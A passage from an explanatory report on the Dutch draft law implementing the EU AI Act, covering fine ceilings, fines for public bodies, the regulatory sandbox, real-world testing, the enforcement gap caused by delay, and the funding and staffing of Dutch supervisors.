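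The AP could, for example, order the Utrecht developer to switch off the image generator within two days or pay €5,000 for each day after that. The amount must be proportionate to the harm and the purpose of the order. The AP can combine such an order with a fine, because the order is meant to end the breach, not punish it.

### The fine ceilings

Article 3.7 takes its maximum fines from Article 99 of the AI Act. For an ordinary company, the ceiling is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups, it is the lower of the two. EU law defines an SME as a business with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million.

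| Breach | Ceiling | Company with €2 billion turnover | SME with €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €700,000 |
| Main duties for high-risk systems; transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €300,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €100,000 |

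For a prohibited practice, a company with €2 billion in annual turnover can be fined up to €140 million, which is 7% of its turnover, because the maximum is the higher of that amount and €35 million. For a small firm the lower amount applies, so one with €10 million in turnover can be fined up to €700,000.

The rule protects small firms, but it also caps fines very low for some of the worst conduct. If the Utrecht company had a turnover of €200,000, the AP could fine it at most €14,000 for the prohibited practice. Three days of penalty payments of €5,000 a day would cost more. For very small providers, the power to close a service therefore matters more than the fine.

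The maximum fine also jumps steeply just above the SME threshold. An SME with €50 million in turnover faces a fine of at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. A company with 300 staff and €60 million in turnover is not an SME, so under the original rule it faces up to €35 million, more than half its annual turnover.

The Commission's proposal for the AI omnibus left the three ceilings unchanged but extended the rule for SMEs to small mid-caps. The final regulation appears to follow the proposal on this point. Small mid-caps are companies above the SME threshold with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million. The ceiling for the company with €60 million in turnover would then be €4.2 million. The Dutch draft needs no new amounts because it requires authorities to apply Article 99's rule for smaller firms.

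These are maximums. When setting a fine, an authority must consider factors such as the seriousness and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the company's size, its cooperation and whether it acted intentionally. It must also take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. In the Dutch system, the AP could fine a company under privacy law and another supervisor could fine it for the same conduct under the AI Act.

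A company can object to a fine and then go to court. The Dutch act implementing the GDPR suspends a fine until the objection and any appeal are over. The draft has no such rule, so under the General Administrative Law Act (Awb) the company would generally have to pay while its objection or appeal is pending.

The Raad voor de rechtspraak expects companies to appeal more often than usual, partly because the fines can be high. It also expects cases from people outside the investigation. For example, if the AP acted against software that assesses benefit claims, residents whose claims the software had helped to assess might be quicker to challenge those decisions. The Raad expects complex cases but no substantial increase in the courts' total workload.

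### Breaches that carry no fine

The AI literacy duty is the clearest example of a rule that an authority can enforce but cannot issue fines for. Article 3.6 lets an authority enforce every part of the Act for which Article 2.2 designates it, including the literacy duty, but Article 3.7 does not list that duty among the breaches that can be fined. If a recruitment agency did nothing to teach its staff about the ranking software they use, the AP could order it to take measures, with a penalty payment if it did not comply.

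A fine might still be possible in a second step, because Article 3.5 lets an authority require an operator to end a breach and Article 3.7 allows a fine for ignoring that demand. If these articles are read literally, the agency could avoid a fine for neglecting AI literacy but be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for disobeying the AP. The government should clarify whether it intends this, since the omnibus had just made the literacy duty lighter.

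The draft also sets no fine for a provider who fails to write down why its Annex III system is not high-risk. It does set fines for failing to register such a system and for misleading an authority that asks about it. Failing to register a high-risk system in critical infrastructure carries no fine either.

Article 3.7 covers some duties that Article 99 does not list by name. One is the duty of certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before using it. Another is the duty to explain to people what part such a system played in a decision that significantly affects them. A rejected benefit applicant who gets no explanation could therefore complain to the AP, which could fine the municipality if the draft allows fines against public bodies.

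Article 7.1 requires a high-risk system's documentation to stay available for ten years after the provider markets the system, even after a bankruptcy. An authority can enforce this with an order or a fine, but neither is much use against a bankrupt company. The duty therefore works only if the provider arranges storage in advance, and the draft does not require the provider to name anyone who will keep the files.

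### Fines for public bodies

The AI Act leaves each member state to decide to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. The Dutch draft neither excludes such fines nor expressly allows them.

Public bodies can probably be fined. The AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer include public authorities, and Article 3.7 allows fines for providers and deployers that breach their duties, without distinguishing between public and private ones. Under Dutch law the state and the municipalities are legal persons, which can commit an administrative offence. The AP has also fined the state before, over the tax administration's use of nationality data.

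That earlier fine had a firmer basis, however, because the Dutch act implementing the GDPR expressly allows the AP to fine public bodies. The AI draft contains no equivalent provision. A municipality facing a fine over its benefits software could argue that parliament would have included one if it had wanted to allow such fines. Adding a sentence to Article 3.7 that expressly allows them would prevent that dispute.

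It is also unclear which maximum fine applies to a municipality. A municipality has no turnover in the ordinary sense and is not an SME, so the fixed maximums of €35 million for a prohibited practice and €15 million for most other breaches would presumably apply. A village with a small budget would then face a far higher maximum, relative to its means, than any SME. The AP would have to rely on proportionality to keep the fine reasonable. An order to stop using the software would often be more useful to residents than a fine, since they ultimately pay the municipality's fines.

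### AI inside regulated products

For high-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, the powers come from the amended product laws instead of chapter 3. The maximum fines are the same, because all five amendments refer to Article 99. The amendments include only its two lower ceilings, since they do not cover the bans. The product laws also leave out the fundamental rights assessment and the right to an explanation, but those apply only to Annex III systems.

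The investigative powers differ more from law to law. The amendments to the Telecommunications Act and the Medical Devices Act expressly extend those laws' special market surveillance powers to high-risk AI, but the amendments to the Cableway Installations Act and the Pleasure Craft Act do not. An inspector examining the AI in a boat's steering system would have to rely on the wording of the existing act, and the company's owner could contest this.

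The laws differ less on the duty to keep documentation available after bankruptcy. Only the amended Telecommunications Act lists a breach of this duty (Article 7.1) as an offence punishable by a fine, so it is uncertain whether an authority can fine the maker of an AI-controlled lift for the same breach. These differences have no obvious policy reason and probably result from fitting the AI rules into five laws with different structures.

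### Costs and requests from abroad

After the investigation, Article 3.9 would also allow the Utrecht company to be charged for the AP's costs. The article does not require the AP to have found a breach. The EU's market surveillance regulation provides for recovering costs in cases of non-compliance, so the ministerial regulation that sets the rates should make clear that a company that has followed the rules does not pay for its inspection.

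Article 3.8 covers investigations that begin elsewhere. If a Belgian authority asked for help because the website also had victims in Belgium, the AP's inspectors could use their ordinary Awb powers to gather information for that authority.

### The missing power to publish

In its implementation test, the AFM objects that the draft has no rules on publishing warnings, supervisory measures and sanctions, and concludes that it could not make them public. It believes Article 99 of the AI Act leaves national legislators room for such rules, and asks for a power like the one it has under the Financial Supervision Act. The AFM says publication has done much to make its supervision effective.

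If the AFM found that a lender's chatbot manipulated people into expensive loans, it could fine the lender but, as it reads the draft law, could not tell other customers. Those customers might never learn that they had reason to complain or claim damages. Other lenders would also miss an example of what the AFM considers manipulation, and such examples are useful while the rules are new.

*Dutch Implementation Of The AI Act* (Schoonewille, 2026) does list public warnings among the draft's powers. The two accounts may concern different powers. An authority can make a company warn its users, and under Article 3.4 it can order a warning on a website. Neither power lets the authority itself publish an offender's name and the reasons for a fine.

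The AFM's conclusion may be too absolute, because Dutch open government law allows authorities to publish information on their own initiative. The AP has used those general rules to publish fines under the GDPR. But the rules require an authority to weigh the company's interests in each case, and were not written for urgent warnings. An explicit power would give every supervisor the same legal basis for publishing, and companies would know in advance when to expect publication. The government does not appear to have publicly replied to the AFM's request.

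## The regulatory sandbox

Chapter 4 of the draft provides for a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which developers can ask the authorities about the AI Act while they are still building a system. The supervisors that can fine companies would also have to advise them through this programme. The Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox.

### What participants would get

In the April letter, the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat described an "NL Sandbox" that would offer legal and technical advice on meeting the Act's requirements. It would provide no technical infrastructure or data, so developers would need their own. The supervisors also hope to use it to learn which new systems are coming and where developers get stuck.

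Aerdts promised a flexible attitude that favours innovation, but ruled out suspending any rules in the sandbox. A company still could not build a face database from scraped photographs there, for example. The name can mislead people who know sandboxes from finance, where supervisors often relax some rules while a firm tests a product on real customers.

Advice alone is limited help, but it is probably enough under EU law. Article 57 of the AI Act (current text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*) requires a "controlled environment" in which companies develop and test systems for a limited time under an agreed plan. The authorities must provide guidance, supervision and support, but the article does not require them to supply computers or data. The draft common EU rules for sandboxes, reproduced on the Norwegian site Europalov, also describe the usual services as guidance,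 advice and supervision. The Dutch supervisors could not just answer questions, however, because they must also supervise any testing in the sandbox.

### How admission works

Article 4.1 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* makes the market surveillance authorities jointly responsible for one sandbox. Each authority handles the systems it would supervise once they were on the market. The AP would therefore decide whether to admit a developer of exam software, and would also advise that developer.

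If several authorities are competent for a system, each can admit the developer to the sandbox. An authority that plans to do so must inform the others but does not need their consent. One reluctant authority therefore cannot block an application, but the developer may receive advice from only one of its future supervisors.

Each authority may limit the capacity it makes available in a given period, and must refuse applications that would exceed the limit. The draft sets no minimum. The AI Act requires sufficient resources for the sandbox, so a limit of zero would be hard to defend, but a very low limit might be defensible. The AFM could not yet estimate how much work the sandbox would bring.

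Article 59 of the AI Act allows developers in a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, under strict conditions, for certain systems that serve a substantial public interest. When an applicant wants to rely on this article, the AP must advise the deciding authority on whether the application meets the conditions. The authority does not have to follow the advice, but approving an application against it would be risky for the developer, because the AP can still enforce the GDPR.

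The draft may assign this advice to the wrong part of the AP. Article 6.1 places all tasks under the implementing act with the AI board member and the separate AI staff. Read literally, the article would have the AI staff assess a data protection question instead of the privacy staff. The Minister of Economic Affairs could also set policy rules on the advice, because the minister's power to set such rules covers most of chapter 4. However, EU law requires the AP to be completely independent in privacy supervision. The government could solve both problems by assigning the advice to the AP as privacy supervisor.

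The minister may settle much of the rest by regulation, including:

- the selection criteria and how to distribute scarce places
- the obligations of participants
- fees, which may differ between types of participant
- a single authority that receives applications on behalf of the others

Article 4.1 also allows the supervisors of products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and drones, to take part in the sandbox. A ministerial regulation must first designate them, and the relevant product law must already contain the AI requirements. The AI omnibus moved machinery to Section B, so this condition now also applies to makers of industrial robots.

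### Protection from fines

Under Article 57, the authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the AI Act if the participant follows the agreed plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. For example, if a developer tests exam software for bias as the AP advised and the test later proves inadequate, the AP cannot fine the developer for that.

The authorities keep their other powers. They can demand changes, and they can suspend a test or end participation if no measure effectively reduces a significant risk. They could presumably also impose penalty payments, since these are not fines. Anyone harmed by an experiment can still claim damages from the developer.

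Protection under other laws, such as the GDPR, is narrower. It applies only if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance.

The wording also leaves some doubt about who has this protection. Article 57 opens the sandbox to "providers" and "prospective providers", but the sentence on AI Act fines mentions only prospective providers. A company that enters with a new version of a product it already sells might have to argue that it is covered.

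Participants receive an exit report and can ask for written proof of the activities they completed successfully in the sandbox. Supervisors and outside assessors must take both documents "positively into account", but neither counts as approval. Developers have to show their weak points to an authority that may later inspect them, and chapter 4 does not bar enforcement staff from seeing sandbox information. A firm that doubts whether its system is lawful may therefore prefer to ask a private lawyer.

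### Testing in real-world conditions

A real-world test lets a developer temporarily try out a high-risk system in its intended setting before it goes on the market. The test can take place inside the sandbox or separately under Article 60 of the AI Act. For a separate test, the developer needs approval of a test plan. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and the test may last six months, which can be extended once by up to another six. Article 60 does not give the developer the sandbox's protection from fines.

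Article 4.2 of the draft lets the market surveillance authority attach conditions to its approval. A developer that breaks these conditions risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches the main high-risk duties. The minister may make rules about the contents of test plans and charging developers for the authority's work.

Under the last paragraph of Article 4.2, a plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, and the developer may go ahead. For a short time afterwards, the authority can still add conditions or withdraw the approval under the Awb, but only to prevent serious consequences for the public interest.

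The AI Act lets member states require explicit approval for tests, so treating a supervisor's silence as approval is a Dutch choice. Automatic approval prevents slow supervisors from delaying developers, but an overstretched authority could let a test on vulnerable people go ahead without having read the plan. The government could limit automatic approval to tests with little risk to health or fundamental rights. A supervisor's silence does not count as admission to the sandbox itself.

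Article 60 originally covered such tests only in the Annex III fields, but the EU's omnibus extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The new rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. For Section B products, a member state may allow tests if it adopts a framework for them and notifies the Commission. The Dutch draft predates this option and contains no such framework.

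### A start-up with a triage tool

Suppose a start-up is developing a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The AP is competent, and so is the IGJ if the program is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The start-up could then apply to either, unless the minister designates a single authority to receive applications. If the AP had no places left, the IGJ could admit the start-up without the AP.

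The start-up would first want to know how to satisfy two sets of rules at once. The omnibus clarified that a system covered by both a Section A product law and Annex III follows the product law's assessment procedure. An outside assessor for medical devices would therefore check compliance with the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. The supervisors could advise on details such as how to combine the risk analyses that the two laws require.

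Dutch regulators could draw on German experience with sandboxes. The German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, simulated one with the digital ministry of the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner, using two start-up cases. According to its *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026), the project began in May 2025 and produced a detailed roadmap showing how the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation work together. Both regulations also apply in the Netherlands, so much of the roadmap should be useful there.

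The start-up also wants to train its program on old patient records from a hospital. Article 59 allows reuse for certain public interests, including health care. The start-up would have to show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be good enough, process the records in a closed environment and delete them afterwards. The AP would advise on whether the plan meets these conditions. Even with a favourable opinion, medical confidentiality could still prevent the hospital from handing over the records.

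Next, the start-up tests the program in an emergency department. The test plan becomes part of the sandbox plan, and the rules on clinical studies of medical devices may also apply. The test shows that the program ranks some older patients too low because their heart attacks cause unusual symptoms. The start-up must correct this, and if it cannot, the authority can stop the test. If the start-up kept to the plan and followed the guidance, it would not face a fine under the AI Act, but a patient who was treated too late because of the ranking could still sue it.

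If the AP alone had advised the start-up, it could still be fined under the IGJ's rules on medical devices. Its protection against a GDPR fine is also uncertain. Under Article 4.1, the AP gives its advice on reusing data to the deciding authority, not to the start-up, so that advice may not count as guidance that protects against such a fine. The start-up would do best to ask at the outset for the IGJ and the AP's privacy staff to help supervise the plan. The AI Act already requires the data protection authority to be involved whenever a system in the sandbox processes personal data.

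### Questions from parliament

Members of three parties asked about the sandbox in the Tweede Kamer's written questions on the April letter. The government does not appear to have published a reply by December 2026, but some of the answers are in the draft and the EU rules.

VVD members asked how one sandbox could serve companies that work on land, on water, in the air and online, and why the government wanted only one. They also asked where a physical sandbox would be and whether the whole country could become one. A single programme seems workable if it mainly offers advice, because each developer would deal with the supervisor for its own field and nobody would need a shared site. It would be less useful to a drone maker, who needs airspace more than legal advice and whose supervisor cannot take part yet. Making the whole country a sandbox would achieve little, because participation requires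 an individual plan and does not suspend any rules.

D66 members asked who could use the sandbox and whether it would be accessible to start-ups, growing companies and research institutions with little legal expertise. Under the European Commission's draft of common EU rules, any provider or prospective provider that meets the conditions should be able to apply. SMEs, including start-ups, would have priority and take part free of charge, while larger companies could be charged, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. Free participation removes the financial barrier, but a small firm may still struggle to work out which authority to approach and what to ask. A single address for applications would help, but Article 4.1 makes this optional.

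JA21 members asked what would prevent experiments from endangering fundamental rights, safety or transparency, and who would supervise activities in the sandbox. The same authorities would supervise them and could stop a test. The main safeguard is therefore their willingness to stop a test by a company they are also trying to help.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) points to the related risk that some countries' authorities will have more resources than others and that providers will seek out less strict sandboxes. The Dutch draft could create the same incentive within the Netherlands, because a developer with two competent supervisors can apply to the more lenient one.

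### Deadline and status

The Netherlands must have a working sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Dutch supervisors had been working towards the earlier date. In 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) wrote that it was preparing a pilot with other supervisors. A proposal for the sandbox followed in March 2025, and that July the AP announced that the definitive version would start by August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules*.

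After the draft appeared in April 2026, Security Management wrote that the AP and the RDI were going to set up the sandbox. Neither authority appears to have announced by December 2026 that the sandbox or a pilot for it was open to developers. The Netherlands therefore seems to have missed its own target, but it still has time to meet the EU deadline.

Part of the sandbox's design depends on common EU rules. The consultation on these rules closed on 30 December 2025, but the Commission had not adopted them by 1 April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The omnibus then required them to cover more subjects, including the role of data protection authorities. The Dutch minister can hardly finalise the admission rules until the EU rules are settled.

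The supervisors could start a pilot sooner, since the Commission's draft encourages pilots before member states have formally designated their authorities. But participants probably could not rely on Article 57's protection from fines until the Dutch act is in force. EUSAiR, a project supported by the AI Office, also offered developers EU-wide pilots, but only from October 2025 to April 2026.

If the Dutch sandbox opens on the last permitted day, a start-up with an Annex III system will have four months to use it before the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027.

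## Delay, money and staff

An AI Act duty can bind a Dutch company before any Dutch authority has the task of enforcing it. An authority can also formally have that task but lack the powers or staff to carry it out. The table shows the Netherlands' progress as of December 2026.

| Subject | Does the duty apply? | Has Dutch law named an enforcer? | What authorities can use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
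| Prohibited practices | Yes | No; the April letter proposes the AP, and the AFM for two of the bans at financial institutions | Privacy law, consumer law, financial law |
| AI literacy | Yes, in its lighter form | No; the draft names the AP, AFM and DNB | Little beyond guidance |
| Transparency | Yes, for most systems | No; the draft names the AP and AFM | The Commission's own powers over some providers; privacy and consumer law |
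| High-risk systems | From December 2027 (Annex III) and August 2028 (Annex I) | No; the draft divides them among all ten authorities | Privacy, financial and product safety law |

AI literacy has the weakest substitute for enforcement under the AI Act, because no older law requires employers to teach their staff about AI. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has published two guides on the subject. After asking organisations about their experiences, it concluded in *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025) that work on AI literacy was developing more slowly than the use of AI, and urged them to do more. The AP currently cannot act under the AI Act against an employer that ignores the guides.

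The Commission began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, the day the transparency rules took effect, as Monterie reported. It can therefore enforce those rules against ChatGPT, but no Dutch authority can yet enforce them against chatbots that fall under national supervision.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, but in August the AP advised some organisations to start work on the assessment they must carry out from December 2027 before using a high-risk system (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*). Without the new law, the AP can give such advice but could not penalise anyone who skipped the assessment.

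### An employer that measures emotions

Suppose that in December 2026 a call centre in Groningen with 200 employees uses software that analyses their voices during calls, infers whether they sound bored or irritated, and gives their team leaders a daily score. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as voices or faces, at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The call centre has no such reason, so it is breaking the Act. A haulage company would not be breaking the Act by using cameras that warn drowsy drivers, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion.

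An employee can complain to the AP in its role as privacy supervisor. The recordings and scores are personal data, so the employer needs a legal basis under the GDPR for using them. Consent will rarely be enough, because employees depend on their employer and cannot easily refuse. The employer would probably cite its interest in good customer service. It would then have to show that the scores are necessary and that this interest outweighs the employees' privacy. That is hard to argue for a practice that EU legislators have banned.

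If the AP finds a GDPR breach, it can order the call centre to stop, attach a penalty payment to the order and impose a fine. The investigation would be harder than one under the AI Act's ban, because the AP would have to examine the employer's reasons and weigh the interests on both sides. The legislators already weighed those interests when they adopted the ban.

The AP can do much less about the supplier. The GDPR mainly binds those who process personal data, so it may not cover a firm that sells the software without handling any recordings. The AI Act also forbids selling a system for this purpose, but no Dutch authority can enforce that yet. The AP could stop this call centre from using the software, but the supplier could still sell it to others.

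The employees could also go to court without waiting for a supervisor. The ban applies directly, and under Dutch civil law a breach of a statutory duty can be an unlawful act. In summary proceedings, a judge could order the employer to switch off the software and set a penalty for each day it stayed on. Employees who could prove harm could claim damages. If the call centre had dismissed someone over low scores, the court could take the ban into account when judging the dismissal.

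The works council has a remedy that does not depend on the AI Act. A Dutch employer needs the council's consent before introducing a system to monitor staff. If the call centre never asked for consent, the council can declare the decision void within a month of discovering that the employer is carrying it out, and then ask the court to stop the monitoring. This is probably the quickest remedy, but it requires an active works council. An individual employee would have to sue the employer and risk losing.

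The following would have to wait for the implementing law:

- a fine under the AI Act, whose highest ceiling applies to prohibited practices
- an order to the supplier to withdraw the software from the market
- an AI Act investigation, including test use under a false name
- a formal complaint under the AI Act to a designated Dutch authority

Waiting could also let the employer escape an AI Act fine altogether. Under the General Administrative Law Act, an authority may impose a sanction only if legislation described both the offence and the sanction before the conduct took place. The AI Act describes the offence but leaves the rules on penalties to the member states. The AP could therefore fine the call centre only for what it did after the Dutch law took effect, and if the call centre stopped a week before then, the AP could probably never fine it under the AI Act.

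### Why the cabinet accepted the delay

In the April letter to the Tweede Kamer, Aerdts cited careful design as the reason for accepting the delay and added that the AI omnibus would probably postpone some of the rules anyway.

The first reason is only partly convincing. The AP and the RDI delivered their final advice in November 2024, nine months before the deadline for designating authorities. The cabinet adopted most of it, but took another seventeen months to publish a draft. The fall of the previous cabinet in June 2025, which the letter does not mention, probably added to the delay. The omnibus cannot explain the missed deadline, because the Commission proposed it only in November 2025, but it helps explain why the cabinet was in less of a hurry afterwards.

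In written questions in the Tweede Kamer, PRO members regretted the delay and said that the cabinet habitually implements digital legislation too late. The government was also late in implementing the EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025. It did not respond to the Council of State's advice on the Dutch implementing bill until 1 April 2026 (Raad van State, 2026).

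CDA members asked how the cabinet would give companies and citizens legal certainty during the delay, and JA21 members asked exactly which powers supervisors had. A public overview would be useful, since a call centre employee can hardly be expected to work out which laws apply in the meantime.

### The risk of an infringement case

The Netherlands missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating authorities and has been in breach of the AI Act since then. The omnibus did not extend the deadline. VVD members asked whether the Commission might start an infringement procedure and whether other countries were also late.

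In such a procedure, the Commission first sends the member state a letter of formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, each with a deadline for a reply. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court can normally order the state to pay only in a second case, if the state has not complied with the first judgment. A faster route to financial penalties exists for states that fail to report how they have implemented a directive, but it does not cover the AI Act, which is a regulation.

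Any fine is therefore years away, and the Netherlands could avoid it by passing the law before the Court rules. It is unclear whether the Commission has opened a case against any member state for failing to appoint its AI authorities. Other member states are late too, and EU legislators gave delays in appointing national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. This may make the Commission more patient, but it does not legally excuse the Netherlands.

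Infringement proceedings would also do little for the call centre's employees, because such proceedings put pressure on the state to pass a law but give the AP no powers while parliament is considering it.

### How far the omnibus reduces the harm

The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which removed the most serious consequence of the delay. The Dutch government had wanted a shorter postponement for Annex III systems but found too little support among the other member states.

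The omnibus did not help with the duties that already applied, and it slightly widened the enforcement gap by adding bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 without a Dutch enforcer. Criminal law already covers much of this conduct, but it is aimed mainly at people who make or spread the images. The new bans also apply to companies that market the tools, and action against those companies currently depends on privacy law and the civil courts.

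Postponement helps only if the supervisors use the extra time to prepare, because an authority that starts hiring only when the law takes effect will not have a trained team on the first day. In 2024, the AP and the RDI urged early preparation and said it would need money.

### The bill after 1 June 2026

The consultation closed on 1 June 2026. Alongside it, the government had to collect a series of formal assessments:

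- implementation and enforcement tests by all the intended market surveillance authorities
- a check of the bill's legal quality by the Ministry of Justice and Security
- legislative advice from the AP
- an assessment by the advisory board on regulatory burden (Adviescollege toetsing regeldruk)
- advice from the Council for the Judiciary

At least two of these are public. The AFM completed its test on 11 June. The Minister of Justice and Security asked the Raad voor de rechtspraak for advice on 7 May, and it replied on 15 July. The AFM and the Raad both wanted changes to the articles as well as the explanation, so the ministry had revision work to do.

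After the revision, the bill goes to the cabinet, which sends it to the Council of State for advice. In April, officials at the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering expected the bill to be ready for the cabinet "around the summer". That was ambitious, as advice on the draft was still arriving in mid-July. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced the cabinet's approval or sent the bill to the House of Representatives. The Council of State's advice normally becomes public only when a bill goes to the House, so the lack of published advice is little indication of the bill's progress.

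The government has not given a firm date for entry into force. Two other Dutch bills implementing EU digital rules give an idea of how long the next steps take. The Council of State received the political advertising bill on 17 July 2025 and gave its advice about seven weeks later, on 3 September. The government then took almost seven months to respond. On the bill on the cybersecurity of digital products, the Council gave its advice on 22 October 2025 (Raad van State, 2025), and the government responded within eight weeks, on 16 December.

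If the AI bill went to the Council of State in mid-January 2027 and moved at a similar pace, it could reach the House between late April and the end of September 2027. Both houses would then have to pass it before 2 December 2027 for supervisors to be in place in time for the Annex III rules. They would have about seven months on the faster schedule, including the summer recess, but two on the slower one, which would be very short for a bill that five parties have already questioned at length.

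The ministerial regulations that divide financial firms and critical infrastructure between supervisors would also have to be ready. The government could shorten the wait by drafting them while parliament debates the bill.

### Who pays

The need to find funding could delay the bill further. Aerdts told the House in a letter that the government would submit the bill only after processing the Council of State's advice and finding full funding. The letter gave no amount. Aerdts wrote that the work was largely new for the supervisors, who were still calculating its cost. They might need extra money or have to set new priorities within their existing budgets.

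PRO members asked whether "full funding" meant that supervisors would get all the extra money they needed. A minister could also meet that condition on paper without new money, by taking inspectors off other work. D66 members asked the cabinet to confirm that existing supervision should not suffer.

Neither the AP nor the RDI appears to have published an estimate of what its AI Act tasks would cost. The AP's overall budget is shrinking. It will be €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). The cut is €3.8 million smaller than the government had announced a year earlier, but larger cuts follow from 2028, and by 2030 the budget will be €49.4 million. The AP says it needs €100 million, but that figure covers all its work, including privacy supervision.

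The AP's budget starts to fall more steeply in 2028, the first full year of the high-risk rules for recruitment, education and public benefits. Unless the government adds money for the AI Act, the AP will take on its largest new task in years with about a sixth less money than in 2026.

The inspectorates' costs fall to several ministries. The RDI belongs to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, the ILT to Infrastructure, the NLA to Social Affairs and the IGJ to Health. Dutch ministers normally have to fund new tasks from their own budgets, so several of them must agree before the bill is fully funded. The draft would let supervisors charge fees, which could cover part of the cost, but a supervisor has to employ experts before it can charge for their work.

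Aerdts, the state secretary who has to find funding for the AI bill, seems to have little room to negotiate. In September, Aerdts had to scale back the national digitalisation strategy because there was no extra money for it (Van Trigt, 2026, *Aerdts moet ambities NDS bijstellen*). A week later, at a committee debate on the government's digital policy, the answer was again that there was no extra money (Reijner, 2026, *Frustraties in de Commissie Digitale Zaken*). Neither decision concerned the AI Act directly.

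### The motion of November 2026

Parliament discussed the funding gap during its debate on the economic ministry's 2027 budget. Earlier that month, members from across the House had called for more coordination in digital policy, especially on cyber resilience. In *Toenemend gemor in Kamer over gebrekkige digitale regie*, Reijner (2026) described an exchange about AI camera glasses as typical of how scattered responsibility was.

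In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (2026), El Boujdaini, Kathmann and Zwinkels asked the government on 17 November to list what supervision of the AI Act requires. They wanted the list before the 2027 spring budget memorandum (Voorjaarsnota), in which the cabinet adjusts its spending plans. In the motion, which replaced an earlier version, they noted that no money had been reserved from 2028 to equip authorities to supervise the Act and monitor the effects of AI on fundamental rights.

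The motion refers to Article 70(3) of the AI Act, which requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The authorities must permanently have enough staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks, and who know the relevant standards and laws. Member states must also report to the Commission every two years on whether these resources are adequate. An authority without these resources would therefore not satisfy the Act, even if parliament had designated it on time.

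The request is only for an inventory, with no amount and no promise to pay, and according to the April letter the authorities were already working out their costs. Its main value is the deadline. The spring memorandum normally appears by 1 June, so an inventory before then would let the cabinet reserve money for 2028 in time. If the cabinet waits for a decision on that money before submitting the bill, the House will probably not receive the bill before the summer of 2027, even if the Council of State is quick.

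It is unclear whether the House has adopted the motion, and the government does not appear to have replied to it by early December. The government could provide the inventory without waiting for a vote, because D66, PRO and CDA members had already asked for much of the same information in written questions.

### Finding the people

Even with enough money, supervisors would have to compete for staff. JA21 members pointed out that AI specialists are scarce and that several authorities were still working out what their new tasks would be. PRO members asked about the same problems at supervisors with little AI experience so far. The AFM has budgeted four posts, which it considers too few. No other intended authority appears to have published a staffing figure for its work under the draft.

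The NLA could probably manage with a few specialists at first, because few lifts contain high-risk AI and the rules for those that do don't apply until August 2028. It could also borrow expertise from the RDI or the AP. The AP has the largest share of the work and needs far more people of its own.

The AP already struggles to handle privacy complaints on time, as Monterie noted in the article on its budget, and reports of data leaks take up much of its capacity. Until the AI law is in force, the call centre employee's complaint joins the same queue as every other privacy complaint.

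Article 6.1 of the draft separates the AP's AI staff from its other staff, which makes shortages harder to solve. If complaints about recruitment software suddenly increased, the AP could not let privacy inspectors help for a few months. It could transfer people permanently, but privacy supervision would then lose them. The government could ease the problem by funding the AI staff separately, so that cuts to the AP's general budget do not affect them and AI work does not take money from privacy supervision.

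## Arguments for dividing or concentrating supervision

In a single-authority model, one body supervises everything the AI Act leaves to the member state, whether the system runs in a lift, a bank or a school. In a divided model, each existing supervisor takes on the AI in its own field. For example, the education inspectorate would check exam software, and the labour inspectorate would check recruitment software.

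The Dutch draft mixes the two approaches. It names ten authorities, but under Article 2.2 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the AP would be the only supervisor for five of the eight Annex III fields and one of several for two more. It would have no role in the eighth, critical infrastructure. If the Netherlands switched to a single authority and chose the AP, an employment agency that ranks applicants with AI would therefore notice no difference, but a bank or a maker of medical devices would.

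The AI Act permits a single supervisory authority, but few bodies would meet its conditions. The government would have to justify taking supervision of products and financial services away from the current supervisors. The single authority would also supervise AI at the police and the immigration service, so it would have to be the AP or another body with the same independence.

### The advice of November 2024

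The Dutch division of tasks goes back to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), the last of three letters the two supervisors wrote at the government's request. They worked with many other supervisors and wanted to resolve the Act's complexity among themselves instead of passing it on to companies.

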